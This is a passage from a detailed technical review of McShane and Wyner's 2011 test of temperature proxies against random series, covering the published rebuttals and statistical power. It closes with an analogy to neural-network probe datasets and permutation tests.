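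In a later comment on McShane and Wyner's paper, the same two researchers described the 2011 test as an extended commentary on RE. They printed RE as 1 minus a ratio of RMSEs, without the squares. An RE of 0.51 in the usual form corresponds to an RMSE 30 percent below that of the calibration average, so the printed formula would give 0.30. Both versions rank the proxies and their random competitors in the same order, but a score from one cannot be compared with a threshold from the other.

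### The design of the test

McShane and Wyner started with the 1,209 series that Mann and colleagues assembled for their 2008 study. They removed 71 that were really reconstructions calibrated to European thermometers, which left 1,138, and reported that their conclusions were the same with all 1,209. They used the series to predict the average land temperature of the Northern Hemisphere in each year from 1850 to 1998. They stopped at 1998 because only 103 of the series continue into 1999. They assumed the data were sound, including the smoothing and gap-filling that climate scientists had already done.

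Earlier studies had usually validated on the beginning and end of the thermometer record. McShane and Wyner instead used every possible block of 30 consecutive years:

1. Hold out one block, such as 1900 to 1929.
2. Use the other 119 years to choose the Lasso's penalty λ. This takes ten rounds of five-fold cross-validation, and the λ with the lowest RMSE wins.
3. Fit the Lasso with that λ to all 119 years.
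4. Predict the 30 held-out temperatures from the proxies and calculate the RMSE.
5. Repeat for the next block, until all 120 blocks from 1850–1879 to 1969–1998 have had their turn.

They then replaced the 1,138 proxies with 1,138 random series and repeated the procedure. The random series were white noise, Brownian motion, or AR(1) series with φ set to 0.25, set to 0.4, or fitted to each proxy. They generated 100 sets of each kind per block, which makes 12,000 runs per kind. The share of random sets that predict a block better than the proxies do estimates the p-value for that block. Refitting the model to each random set gives that set the same opportunity to overfit as the real proxies.

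The 120 blocks amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests. Neighbouring blocks share 29 of their 30 years, and only four blocks fit into 149 years without overlapping. Even separate blocks are related, because temperature is autocorrelated. McShane and Wyner tried to reduce the overlap by scoring only the middle 20 years of each block, and they also ran the test with 60-year blocks. Neither change altered their general conclusions.

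### Predictions from temperature alone

Before testing random series, McShane and Wyner compared the proxies with two models that use no proxies. The first always predicts the average temperature of the 119 training years. The proxies did better than this constant on only 57 percent of the blocks, or about 68 of the 120. A constant is hard to beat when the signal is weak because, although it misses every change, it avoids the errors that come from estimating weights for many uninformative predictors.

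The second was an ARMA model, which predicts each year's temperature from earlier temperatures and earlier prediction errors. McShane and Wyner allowed up to five of each and chose how many to use with a criterion that penalises extra terms. This model did better than the proxies on 86 percent of the blocks.

Neither model could replace a reconstruction. An ARMA forecast soon settles at the long-term average, so it would assign nearly the same temperature to every year of the Middle Ages. The comparison still shows how much of a 30-year block can be predicted from the persistence of temperature alone.

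The proxies had an advantage on the last block, 1969 to 1998. The constant and the ARMA model both missed the warming, while the forecast from the proxies rose. The forecast also moved in the same direction as temperature in 21 of the 29 year-to-year changes, which would happen by chance with a probability of 0.026. This is some evidence of a real signal, because two series can both drift upward without their year-to-year changes matching. However, it comes from a single block with an unusually strong trend.

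### Predictions from random series

The outcome depended on how smooth the random series were.

| Random series | Typical error compared with the proxies | Blocks on which the proxies were significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | Similar | Many of the early and late blocks |
| AR(1), φ = 0.25 or 0.4 | Larger, and more variable | Very few, mostly near the two ends |
| AR(1), φ fitted to each proxy | Smaller | None |
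| Brownian motion | Smaller | None |

With white noise, the Lasso kept very few series, so its predictions stayed close to the training average. The proxies predicted significantly better than white noise on many early and late blocks, but significantly worse on some middle blocks.

The two smoothest kinds of random series predicted held-out temperatures better than the proxies did, although they contained no information about climate. They could do this because temperature is itself persistent. Suppose the held-out block is 1900 to 1929. The Lasso fits a combination of Brownian series to temperature in the training years, which include 1899 and 1930. Each series changes slowly, so the combination starts the block near the temperature of 1899 and drifts to near that of 1930 by the end. Temperature usually stays near the level of the surrounding decades too, so this is often a better prediction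 than the average of all 119 years.

McShane and Wyner therefore distinguish short-term persistence in a climate signal, which a smooth random series can imitate after fitting, from long-term change, which only a series with a real connection to temperature can follow. The random series' match to short-term persistence comes from the thermometer readings on either side of the block, so they cannot reconstruct the temperature in the year 1400.

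More puzzlingly, AR(1) series with φ at 0.25 or 0.4 did worse than white noise. McIntyre and McKitrick listed this among the new and surprising findings in their comment and called for further investigation. It may be because slightly smoother series match the training temperatures by accident more often, so the Lasso keeps more of them. But their autocorrelation fades within about five years, so their predictions for the 20 years in the middle of the block are noise.

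Whatever the explanation, the result matters for earlier work because these values of φ came from climate studies that used such series as their null model. McShane and Wyner concluded that climate researchers had been testing proxies against a particularly weak null model. A proxy set could predict better than these series and still predict worse than a constant.

They also considered whether the test was unfair to local records. Tree rings in Montana might follow temperature in Montana well but the hemispheric average poorly. In a second version, they used the Lasso to select, from 1,732 local temperature series, the ones that best predicted the hemispheric average. They then predicted each selected series from the proxies and combined these predictions into a hemispheric one. The errors were somewhat smaller than in the direct version, but the fitted AR(1) series and Brownian motion still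 did at least as well as the proxies.

### Why the first and last blocks flatter the proxies

The proxies did best near the ends of the record, where climate scientists had traditionally validated their models. On roughly the first 20 blocks, they matched the ARMA model. Several features of these blocks make it easier to score well.

The thermometer record begins with its coldest years and ends with its warmest. A model that has learned only that the early years were cold will therefore do much better than the calibration average. Bürger (2007), in *On the verification of climate reconstructions*, showed how strongly this affects RE. If Δ is the difference between the average temperatures of the validation and calibration periods, measured in standard deviations of the validation temperatures, then

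RE = (CE + Δ²) / (1 + Δ²)

A reconstruction that gives the correct average for the validation period but no information about individual years has a CE of 0. Its RE is also 0 if the calibration and validation periods have the same average, but 0.5 if their averages differ by one standard deviation.

Bürger used the calendar year as an example of a worthless predictor. He fitted a straight line to the temperatures of the calibration period, 1917 to 1980, and extended it back to 1854. Temperature had risen during calibration, so the line correctly predicted colder conditions before 1917. Its RE was 0.56, higher than the 0.51 reported in 1998, even though its CE was −0.70. Any proxy with an accidental trend in the right direction would get a similarly inflated RE.

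The position of the block also affects how well the random series predict temperature. An interior block has training years on both sides, so a smooth random series fitted to those years is close to the right temperature at both ends of the block. The first and last blocks have training years on only one side, so a Brownian series can be close to the right temperature at that end but then drifts away from it. The random series are therefore a weaker benchmark for the proxies in the first and last blocks.

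McShane and Wyner add that everyone in the field knows what the two end periods look like. These periods are therefore not fully held out, although McShane and Wyner could only speculate about how much this knowledge had influenced the collection and processing of proxies or the choice of models.

There is also a good argument for using the end blocks. Reconstructing medieval temperatures means extrapolating from one end of the thermometer record, so Brownian motion's ability to fill a gap between two known periods is irrelevant. McShane and Wyner replied that real proxies are smooth too, and should also match the years on either side of a gap. Since proxies are also supposed to contain information about temperature, they should fill the gap better than noise does.

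They tested the end blocks separately with a different model, which used ten principal components of the 93 proxies that reach back 1,000 years, together with the temperatures of neighbouring years. For each kind of random series, they generated 1,000 sets and counted how often a set predicted each block better than the model did.

| Random series | Better than the model, 1850–1879 | Better than the model, 1969–1998 |
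|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.25 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.4 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| AR(1), φ fitted to each proxy | 24.1% | 20.6% |
| Brownian motion | 16.4% | 32.2% |

Changing the null model raises the p-value from 0.001 or less to between 0.16 and 0.32. Even against the smoothest series, the proxies did better than most of the random sets, as one would expect from a weak signal, but this could also easily happen without any signal.

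Bürger had tried another way of removing the advantage of the end periods. Using 22 proxies and 127 years of data, he chose the calibration years at random, so that both the calibration and validation sets contained cold and warm years. The proxies' RE fell to about 0.25, from earlier estimates of about 0.5, while random predictors still reached about 0.1. The proxies were significantly better than the random predictors with almost every statistical method he tried. This result is more favourable to proxies than McShane and Wyner's, but randomly chosen validation years have close neighbours in the calibration set. Bürger attributed the random predictors' remaining skill to memory between neighbouring years, and suspected that it had inflated the proxies' scores too.

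### Real and random series in the same regression

In a second test, McShane and Wyner combined the 1,138 proxies with 1,138 random series in one table of 2,276 predictors and ran the Lasso with cross-validation on the 119 training years. They then calculated what share of the series kept by the Lasso was random and averaged this share over the 120 blocks.

| Random series added to the proxies | Random share of the selected series |
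|---|---|
| White noise | 37.8% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.25 | 43.5% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.4 | 47.9% |
| AR(1), φ fitted to each proxy | 53.0% |
| Brownian motion | 27.9% |

If the proxies had a much stronger signal than the noise, the share of random series among those the Lasso selects should be close to zero. If real and random series were interchangeable, that share should be about 50 percent. McShane and Wyner concluded that the Lasso selects random series about as often as proxies and does not find substantially more signal in the proxies.

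This is a fair description of the fitted AR(1) series, which are closest to the proxies in smoothness, but it is less accurate for the two extremes, white noise and Brownian motion. The Lasso selected 1.6 proxies for every white-noise series and 2.6 for every Brownian one, so Brownian motion has the lowest share in this test, even though it was one of the two best predictors when used alone. A likely reason is that a few Brownian series are enough to follow the slow changes in temperature, but they are too smooth to match the yearly fluctuations. The Lasso would then use the proxies for those, since they are the only jagged candidates.

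The share of selected series is also an imperfect measure of signal because it ignores the size of each series' weight. A few strong proxies could account for most of the prediction even if the Lasso also selected many random series with small weights. The proxies also resemble one another, and the Lasso tends to keep only a few of a group of similar predictors. The 1,138 proxies may therefore offer fewer distinct candidates than 1,138 independent random series, which would raise the random share even if some proxies were informative. The test shows no sign of a dominant signal but cannot rule out a weak one.

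### What McShane and Wyner concluded

Their abstract contains the broadest version of the claim, that the proxies do not predict temperature significantly better than unrelated random series. Their results support this for the fitted AR(1) series and Brownian motion. But the proxies did significantly better than the more jagged series on some blocks, and the body of the paper acknowledges this.

In *Rejoinder* (2011), a reply to 13 published discussions of the paper, McShane and Wyner wrote that a small change in the fitting method, the kind of random series or the held-out block can turn a significant result into an insignificant one. They also reported that their findings held under many such changes, including other regression methods, 60-year blocks, validation only at the ends and local temperature as the target. An exception was a simple weighted average of the proxies, which did better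 than equally simple averages of every kind of random series but still predicted poorly, with larger errors than the Lasso.

McShane and Wyner noted that their test covers yearly temperatures in blocks of a few decades, during a period when temperature mostly varied little. In the original paper, they wrote that the test provides little information about how well proxies predict temperatures hundreds or thousands of years ago, and that proxies may well detect changes as large as the end of an ice age. They assumed that the relationship between proxies and temperature is linear and stationary. They also noted that the main evidence for human-caused warming comes from basic physics and climate models, so it does not depend on reconstructions.

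McShane and Wyner considered several explanations for the result. The proxies may be too weakly connected to yearly hemispheric temperature. The Lasso may be a poor method for these data, though they thought this implausible because other methods gave similar results. The signal may also have been weak because the data weren't smoothed first. Smoothing might strengthen it, but would also increase accidental correlations and require arbitrary choices about how much to smooth.

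The remaining possibility is that the smooth random series are too strict a standard. Caspar Ammann and Eugene Wahl raised this objection to McIntyre and McKitrick's simulations in 2007, warning that such a standard would reject reconstructions that contain real climate information. McShane and Wyner agreed that smoother random series reduce the power of the test, but considered them necessary because, with more jagged series, the temperature record's own predictability would be attributed to the proxies.

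## Why a real signal can lose to random series

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published McShane and Wyner's *A Statistical Analysis of Multiple Temperature Proxies* with 13 discussions. Several discussants argued that proxies can contain a temperature signal and still predict worse than smooth random series. If so, the result for the 1,138 proxies could be a false negative. In their rejoinder, McShane and Wyner defended most of their choices but conceded that the test has little power.

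### A test on real temperatures

The most direct way to learn whether a test misses real signals is to run it on data with a known signal, which is called a positive control. Smerdon, a climate scientist at Columbia University, built one from thermometer records (Smerdon 2011). The proxies come from 283 cells of the five-degree grid that climatologists use, so he drew 283 local temperature series at random from around the world. Those from the Northern Hemisphere are part of the average being predicted, so the set certainly contains information about it.

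Smerdon made five versions of this set. One had no added noise, and in three others white noise made up 50, 80 or 94 percent of each series' variance. In the fifth, 86 percent of the variance was AR(1) noise with φ = 0.32, which Mann and colleagues had argued in 2007 is typical of proxies. He then used the Lasso on each version to predict the same 120 blocks.

Even the noise-free series predicted with some error, because 283 places do not cover the hemisphere. The errors grew as Smerdon added noise. The temperature series with 86 percent AR(1) noise and those with 94 percent white noise predicted about as well as the real proxies or worse, and both sets predicted worse than the fitted AR(1) series and Brownian motion. Yet simple area-weighted averages of the Northern Hemisphere series in these two sets had correlations of 0.73 and 0.62, respectively, with hemispheric temperature. Smerdon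 concluded that the test is prone to false negatives and cannot measure how well proxies record temperature.

McShane and Wyner called the simulation clever and accepted that their test had rejected series known to contain a signal. They objected to the two correlations, which Smerdon had calculated without holding out any years. They reported that, on the same years, the Lasso had RMSEs of 0.070 and 0.108 °C, against 0.223 and 0.266 °C for the averages. This comparison favours the Lasso because its weights are fitted to those temperatures. Smerdon's weights depended only on location, so overfitting cannot explain a correlation of 0.73.

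The comparison on held-out blocks is more informative. The Lasso predicted as well as averaging or better in all 13 cases. However, the noisy temperatures, which contained a known signal, predicted better than random series when averaged but not when used with the Lasso.

McShane and Wyner tried two other positive controls. In one, they left the local temperatures intact and added pure-noise series, for example 283 of each. In the other, they multiplied each temperature series by a different random number before adding noise. The Lasso detected the signal easily both times. They concluded that the Lasso is perhaps underpowered when the predictors are very noisy and all deserve about the same weight, and suggested that these two controls might be closer to real data. The first control is hard to defend as realistic, because it includes 283 temperature series with no added noise, and McShane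 and Wyner had stressed how little any single proxy explains.

Smerdon's control is also limited because he drew the locations and the noise only once. The noisy temperatures supplied 283 predictors, while the random series supplied 1,138, and he suspected that random series do well partly because there are so many to choose from. He pointed out that other researchers had validated reconstructions using only a few dozen proxies, and that nobody had tried the random-series test with so few. McShane and Wyner thought that accounting for the sampling differences was unlikely to change the overall result.

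### A weak signal spread over many series

Tingley (2011), in *Spurious predictions with random time series*, blamed the Lasso for the proxies' poor result. A calculation shows why the choice of method could matter. Suppose every proxy equals temperature plus independent noise with a standard deviation four times that of temperature, a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/4. Temperature then accounts for 1/17 of each proxy's variance, or 6 percent, which matches the noisiest of Smerdon's sets, and each proxy has a correlation of 0.24 with temperature. Averaging 1,138 such proxies leaves the temperature signal unchanged and divides the noise by √1138, or about 34. The noise is then 0.12 times as large as the signal, and the average has a correlation of 0.99 with temperature.

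The Lasso cannot take full advantage of this because it sets small weights to zero. Craigmile and Rajaratnam (2011) noted that it works well when a few predictors matter a lot and the rest not at all, but they thought it quite feasible that proxies predict temperature collectively although each contributes very little. They also noted that the Lasso can never keep more predictors than there are observations. With 119 training years, it has to discard at least 1,019 of the 1,138 proxies. Even an equal average of the remaining 119 would contain three times as much noise as the average of all 1,138.

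To test this, Tingley simulated a temperature series of 149 values by adding AR(1) noise to a rising straight line. He made 1,138 artificial proxies by adding white noise to the temperature series, then fitted two models to the first 119 values and predicted the last 30. One model averaged all the proxies and regressed temperature on the average, while the other used the Lasso. Over 1,000 repetitions, averaging had the smaller error at every noise level he tried. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/4, the Lasso's error was about 7.5 times as large. With the Lasso, very smooth random series also predicted better than the noisier proxies, as in the 2011 test.

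McShane and Wyner replied that Tingley had set the Lasso's penalty in a non-standard way. He fixed λ at 0.05 times the smallest value that removes every predictor, which is a very light penalty. When they chose λ by cross-validation, as in their own paper, the Lasso's error was about half as large. If that ratio holds at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/4, the Lasso's error would still be nearly four times that of averaging.

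McShane and Wyner also argued that the simulation made averaging look unrealistically good. Every artificial proxy responds to temperature in the same way, so their average is almost a copy of the series being predicted. Even a model given the true slope of the line and the true φ did about 13 times worse than averaging in some settings, because it could not know each year's random shock. They added that the simulated temperature looks nothing like real temperature. Tingley's line rises by 37 units over the record, while the fluctuations around it have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the trend makes up about 99 percent of the variance.

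McShane and Wyner then gave each artificial proxy its own response to temperature, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. At the lowest noise level, the Lasso's error was less than a fifth of the error from averaging. But this distribution gives 37 percent of the proxies a negative response, so their signals partly cancel in a plain average. Climate scientists usually know from biology or chemistry which way a proxy should respond, and can reverse its sign if necessary before averaging. Each side had chosen a simulation that suited its preferred method, and the real proxies probably lie between the two simulations.

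McShane and Wyner accepted the main point, that Tingley's results, taken together, suggest a large set of weakly informative proxies might never reach significance against smooth random series. They attributed this to the problem itself, since the real proxies also failed the test with Tingley's averaging method and with his proposed version of the Lasso, which shrinks the weights towards a common value instead of zero.

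### Averaging the real proxies

Smerdon had suggested that composite-plus-scale, which averages the proxies and then rescales the average to match temperature, might give a different result from the Lasso. McShane and Wyner tried this method with all their types of random series, weighting each Northern Hemisphere proxy by the cosine of its latitude and ignoring the Southern Hemisphere.

The proxies did better on average than every kind of random series and had smaller errors on most of the blocks. The difference was highly significant on the first few and last few blocks against the more jagged series, but it did not appear to be significant against the smoother ones. The proxies also did much worse than the ARMA model overall and no better than a constant.

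The rescaling probably explains part of this mixed result. Suppose a reconstruction has the same average and variance σ² as temperature, and a correlation of r with it. Its mean squared error is then

σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2(1 − r)σ²

whereas a constant equal to the average has an error of σ². The reconstruction does better than the constant only if r is above 0.5. With r at 0.4 its error is 1.2σ², although the same reconstruction, shrunk by regression, would have an error of 0.84σ². An unrelated series has an expected error of about 2σ² whether it is smooth or jagged, which fits McShane and Wyner's observation that all the random series had strikingly similar errors.

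Fixed weights are an advantage when the question is only whether proxies contain any temperature signal, because they prevent random series from being fitted to the temperatures on either side of a block. McShane and Wyner objected that fixed weights ignore how well temperatures can be predicted from other temperatures, but that objection concerns a broader question. The rerun is therefore modest evidence of a real signal, weakened because the proxies did not significantly outperform smooth random series in individual blocks.

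### Whether the random series inherit a climate signal

Ammann and Wahl (2007), in *The importance of the geophysical context in statistical evaluations of climate reconstruction*, argued that McIntyre and McKitrick's random series set too strict a standard. Climate changes slowly, so a proxy that records it is smoother than its noise alone would be. Random series that copy the proxy's full autocorrelation function also copy this extra smoothness. In their view, these series therefore contain some climate signal, which makes the threshold too high "by construction".

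The size of the effect depends on the strength of the signal. If temperature makes up a share w of a proxy's variance and the noise is independent of it, the proxy's autocorrelation at lag k is

w × (autocorrelation of temperature) + (1 − w) × (autocorrelation of noise)

In Smerdon's typical proxy, w is 0.14, and the lag-one autocorrelation is 0.32 for the noise and about 0.6 for temperature. The proxy's own lag-one autocorrelation is then 0.14 × 0.6 + 0.86 × 0.32 = 0.36, which makes it hardly smoother than the noise. If a proxy has equally little signal but a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.5, temperature still contributes only 0.08 of that 0.5. The objection is therefore weak against the AR(1) series that McShane and Wyner fitted to weak proxies. It is stronger against McIntyre and McKitrick's series, because noise like that in Smerdon's proxy has almost no autocorrelation at lags beyond ten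 years, so any that remains in the proxy must come from climate.

Ammann and Wahl also objected that McIntyre and McKitrick had looked only at the validation period. They thought a random series should count as a competitor only if it also fitted the calibration period reasonably well, so they required its RE in calibration to be at least 0.75 times its RE in validation. The 1998 reconstruction consists of segments, each with its own calibration, because more proxies are available in later centuries. With this requirement, ten of the eleven segments Ammann and Wahl had reproduced were significant at the 95 percent level, and the one beginning in 1600 reached 89 percent. The disputed segment beginning in 1400 reached 99 percent.

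In their discussion of McShane and Wyner's 2011 paper, Wahl and Ammann (2011) gave the count as 10 of 12, with the other two at 89 and 94 percent. They complained that McShane and Wyner had quoted their objection to the strict threshold without mentioning that most of the reconstruction had passed it.

The extra requirement is reasonable in principle, since a reconstruction that fits its own calibration period badly is not trustworthy. But Ammann and Wahl set the ratio at 0.75 after seeing that the lowest value among their reproduced segments was 0.82, which makes the significance levels less convincing. They also tested a different method and used a single validation period, so their result does not contradict the 2011 result.

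McShane and Wyner accepted lower power to keep the false-positive rate at the intended level. In their rejoinder, they added that their smoother series resemble the complicated noise in real proxies much more closely than the usual alternatives do.

### How random series become interpolation

Alexey Kaplan, another climate scientist at Columbia, asked what the random series have that the proxies lack. He repeated the test with ridge regression, which can be solved exactly. Brownian motion and AR(1) series with φ of 0.9 or more predicted better than the proxies, as they had with the Lasso.

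Put the random series in a table X with one row per year and p columns, one for each series. The subscript c marks the calibration years and v the held-out years. To keep the algebra short, measure temperature y as a deviation from its average, so that the model needs no constant, and write the ridge penalty as pλ. The fitted weights are

β = (X_c′X_c + pλI)⁻¹ X_c′y_c

where ′ exchanges rows and columns, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since (X_c′X_c + pλI)X_c′ equals X_c′(X_cX_c′ + pλI), the same weights can be written as

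β = X_c′(X_cX_c′ + pλI)⁻¹ y_c

The predictions for the held-out years are X_vβ. Dividing both products by p and writing S for XX′/p gives

ŷ_v = S_vc (S_cc + λI)⁻¹ y_c

The predictions depend on the random series only through S, which has one row and one column per year. Its entry for years i and j is the product of the two years' values, averaged over all p series. For independent AR(1) series with a variance of 1, this average approaches the covariance φ^|i−j| as p grows. With 1,138 series, a typical entry is within about 0.04 of that limit. Calling the table of limits Φ,

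ŷ_v → Φ_vc (Φ_cc + λI)⁻¹ y_c

The result is a fixed formula that no longer depends on the individual random numbers. It fills in the missing temperatures from the known ones, giving more weight to nearby years. Statisticians call it simple kriging, and atmospheric scientists call it optimal interpolation.

Four years are enough to see how it works. Suppose thermometer readings exist for years 1 and 4, the researcher holds out years 2 and 3, and φ is 0.9. The covariance between years 1 and 4 is 0.9³ = 0.729. Year 2 has a covariance of 0.9 with year 1 and 0.81 with year 4. If λ is zero, the weights for year 2 are

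on y₁: (0.9 − 0.81 × 0.729) / (1 − 0.729²) = 0.66

on y₄: (0.81 − 0.9 × 0.729) / (1 − 0.729²) = 0.33

and for year 3 they are the other way round. If year 1 was 0.3 °C below average and year 4 was 0.3 °C above it, the predictions are −0.10 and +0.10 °C, which lie on the straight line between the two readings. Raising λ to 0.1 pulls them towards the average, to about −0.07 and +0.07 °C.

In a longer gap, the known years have influence only if φ is high. The following table gives the weight on each of the two nearest known years for a year exactly halfway between them, again with λ at zero. The weights total 1, and the remainder goes to the long-run average.

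| φ | Known years 15 years away on each side | Known years 30 years away on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Series with φ at 0.4 therefore carry no information about the middle of a 30-year block, while series with φ at 0.99 give nearly the average of the temperatures on either side. The last column suggests that longer holdout blocks didn't help the proxies beat the random series because very smooth series can interpolate across 60 years almost as well as across 30. Schmidt, Mann and Rutherford (2011) had objected that 30 years is too short to diagnose skill and that the 2008 study used 46.

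Kaplan confirmed the theory with 100 sets of random series with φ at 0.99. Their average holdout error typically differed by 0.0013 °C from the error he calculated for infinitely many series, and by 0.0054 °C from the simple kriging error. The derivation strictly applies only to ridge regression, but the different kinds of predictors ranked much the same with ridge regression as with the Lasso. For AR(1) series fitted to each proxy, Φ becomes the average of 1,138 such tables, and the smoothest proxies supply nearly all of the covariance between distant years.

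This changes the meaning of the p-value. A hundred sets of very smooth random series produce a hundred nearly identical predictions, so the share of sets that beat the proxies on a block will usually be close to 0 or 1. That share mainly shows whether the proxies did better or worse than one particular interpolation. Kaplan traced the problem to McShane and Wyner's decision to keep the temperatures fixed and replace the predictors with random series. The traditional test of a regression keeps the predictors and measures how well they would fit other, unrelated temperatures.

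Kaplan noted that replacing the predictors would suit a model in which temperature predicts the proxies. Haran and Urban (2011) also recommended such models as more appropriate, and objected to putting yearly tree rings and heavily smoothed borehole records into one regression without allowing for their differences. Rougier (2011) recommended them too, reporting that they extrapolate better. McShane and Wyner replied that statisticians had developed the approach for laboratory-like settings with tight causal relationships, and that modeling the relationship in either direction should give similar predictions.

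The same algebra shows how a real signal would enter. If each proxy is b times temperature plus independent white noise with a variance of 1, S approaches b²yy′ plus I. Years with similar temperatures then look alike across the proxies, even if they are centuries apart. Substituting this into the ridge formula gives

ŷ_v = y_v × b²|y_c|² / (b²|y_c|² + 1 + λ)

where |y_c|² is the sum of the squared calibration temperatures. With temperature scaled to a variance of 1, 119 training years, a small λ and b at 1/4, the fraction is 0.88, so ridge regression would recover nearly the full temperature of every held-out year. The real proxies came nowhere near this in Kaplan's test. Tingley's assumption of identical responses and independent noise therefore cannot describe them well, at least at that signal strength. Their shared signal must be weaker, or much of their noise must be shared too.

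### What proxies add to temperature's own persistence

Kaplan objected to McShane and Wyner's interpretation more than to their calculations. He said they had compared two skilful models and concluded "that a loser is useless". When one source is more accurate than another, weather services combine the two rather than discard the less accurate measurement.

A predictor that is less accurate on its own can still improve a better one when the two are combined. Suppose interpolation predicts temperature with a typical error of 0.20 °C, the proxies have a typical error of 0.30 °C, and the two errors are independent. The best weighted average gives interpolation a weight of 0.69 and the proxies 0.31. Its error variance is 1/(1/0.20² + 1/0.30²) = 0.028, so its typical error is 0.17 °C. Adding the proxies therefore reduces the mean squared error of interpolation by 31 percent.

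Kaplan therefore proposed building a model of temperature's own persistence, adding the proxies, and testing whether their contribution is significant. Added value can be measured on held-out data as

1 − (mean squared error with proxies) / (mean squared error without them)

A random series that only interpolates would improve predictions little here, because the model already interpolates between neighbouring temperatures. A proxy would have to add information that those temperatures do not contain. This approach also avoids penalising proxies for being less smooth than the target.

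McShane and Wyner endorsed this standard and called for more research on it. Their analysis also showed that ignoring persistence distorts estimates of uncertainty. They compared two models based on ten principal components of the proxies, one of which also used the temperatures of the two neighbouring years, and got essentially identical reconstructions. In the model without neighbouring temperatures, yearly random errors and uncertainty about the proxies' weights contributed about equally to the total uncertainty. Smoothing averages away the yearly errors, so this model's uncertainty bands became very narrow. In the other model, most of the uncertainty came from the weights, which smoothing does not remove, so the bands stayed wide. They thought this explained why published uncertainty ranges for smoothed reconstructions were typically so narrow.

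The proxies' added value within the thermometer period is still an imperfect guide to their value for the Middle Ages, when the persistence model has no readings to interpolate and the proxies must supply all the information. Tingley made the related point that the longer the gap in the readings, the weaker a signal can be and still predict better than a random series. Even extremely noisy proxies should therefore predict better than random series across a gap of several centuries. This argument holds only if the proxies' relationship with temperature is stationary.

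### Why power is low with any method

The smooth random series remained hard to beat when McShane and Wyner changed the fitting method, the blocks or the target, so one unusual choice did not produce the result. But a test can give the same result in every variation because it has low power in all of them.

McShane and Wyner accepted that possibility in the last part of their rejoinder, writing that the temperature record is short, highly autocorrelated and "blocky", so its effective sample size is far below 149. Richard Davis and Jingchen Liu, in another of the discussions, had found that the record consists of only three or possibly four distinct segments. As a simplified case, suppose four segments are separated by three steps, each equally likely to go up or down. An unrelated series that steps at the same times then has a 1 in 8 chance of matching all three directions, so even a proxy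 that matched every step could not reach the 5 percent level on direction alone.

McShane and Wyner concluded that failure to beat the fitted AR(1) series and Brownian motion is "endemic to the problem". They wrote that power will be low and uncertainty high unless researchers find proxies that strongly predict yearly temperature. This weakens the broad claim in their abstract, because a test that would probably miss a weak signal provides little evidence that the signal is absent. The result also doesn't support the claim that these proxies have passed a strict test.

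A positive control can show how low the power is, but only if the planted signal resembles the real one. Schmidt, Mann and Rutherford used two climate models to simulate the past millennium, then made pseudo-proxies, which are artificial records that combine a known climate signal with noise. They complained that McShane and Wyner had misused the term for series with no signal. They found that the Lasso seriously underestimated past temperature changes in their tests, while the method from the 2008 study did much better. They argued that poor results from bad methods cannot show that no method works.

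McShane and Wyner found a mistake in how these tests had centred the predictions of the competing methods. Correcting it reduced those methods' prediction errors by about 15 to 20 percent and brought the results much closer together. They also found that the simulated temperatures were smoother than the real ones, and that the simulated proxies differed strikingly from real proxies in their autocorrelation and in their correlation with hemispheric temperature. Success on such data may therefore not carry over to tree rings, and the same caution applies to Smerdon's and Tingley's simulations.

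### The temperature signal in proxies today

Smerdon had pointed out that statistical reconstructions are neither the main nor the most compelling evidence that proxies respond to climate. Researchers also study this response through laboratory experiments, field observations and models of how each record forms. These methods don't depend on the 149-year record of hemispheric temperature that makes the 2011 test so weak.

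The strength of the temperature signal varies by type of proxy. Anchukaitis and Smerdon report that most tree-ring records from the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere respond mainly to moisture. Trees at high altitudes and latitudes can provide skilful temperature reconstructions, particularly when researchers measure the density of the wood formed late in the growing season instead of ring width. Corals record tropical sea temperatures with a high signal-to-noise ratio, but usually only for the last few centuries.

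The 2011 test did not make these distinctions. The collection from Mann and colleagues' 2008 study included 926 tree-ring series, which had to meet standards for length, number of samples and agreement between trees at the same site, but not for sensitivity to temperature. Many of the 1,138 series may therefore have contained little temperature signal, which would make it harder for the Lasso to find the useful ones. Researchers have since compiled records chosen for their sensitivity to temperature, including the collection used for the reconstruction that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change featured in 2021.

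McShane and Wyner's own reconstruction gave an 80 percent probability that 1997 to 2006 was the warmest decade of the past thousand years. Schmidt, Mann and Rutherford obtained 86 percent after removing proxies they considered unreliable, and up to 99 percent when they also went from ten principal components to four. They warned against taking the highest figure literally, because it did not account for possible systematic errors in the data and depended on the choice of method.

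The detailed temperature history is less certain than the comparison with the present. McShane and Wyner found that 27 methods with very similar errors on held-out temperatures produced very different curves for the past thousand years, so accuracy in the thermometer period does not show which curve is right. Eleven years later, Anchukaitis and Smerdon still found substantial uncertainty about the first millennium, the size of slow temperature changes and the cooling after volcanic eruptions. They criticised the panel's 2021 report for featuring a single reconstruction with nearly constant uncertainty, when its two previous reports had each compared more than a dozen. These uncertainties did not change their conclusion about the warmth of the late 20th century.

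## Where neural-network activations have the same dependence

McShane and Wyner needed smooth random series because their 149 temperatures form one continuous record in which each year's temperature is similar to the previous year's. Some datasets for neural-network probes have the same structure and others have none, depending on how researchers collect and label the examples.

| Climate research | Probe research | Where the match holds | Where it breaks |
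|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Activation dimension | Many predictors, most of them weak on their own | A network computes all its activations from one input, so they can be highly redundant |
| Year | Token in a document | Neighbours resemble each other | There are many documents, and activations change in character from start to end |
| Year | Separate prompt | Each is one row of the regression | Prompts have no natural order, so they have no autocorrelation |
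| Temperature | Label | Both are the target of the fit | A label may be constant throughout a document, or the researcher may assign it at random |
| Holdout block | Held-out document | Both keep most close neighbours out of training | A held-out document has no training data on either side to interpolate between |
| One history since 1850 | One dataset and one network | Both are limited samples | Researchers can usually collect more data, and can rerun or alter the network |

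### When shuffling the labels is enough

A permutation test assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labels is equally likely if the null hypothesis is true. If a researcher ranks the real ordering's score together with the scores of n shuffled orderings, it is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses this property to test whether a language model saw a benchmark during training.

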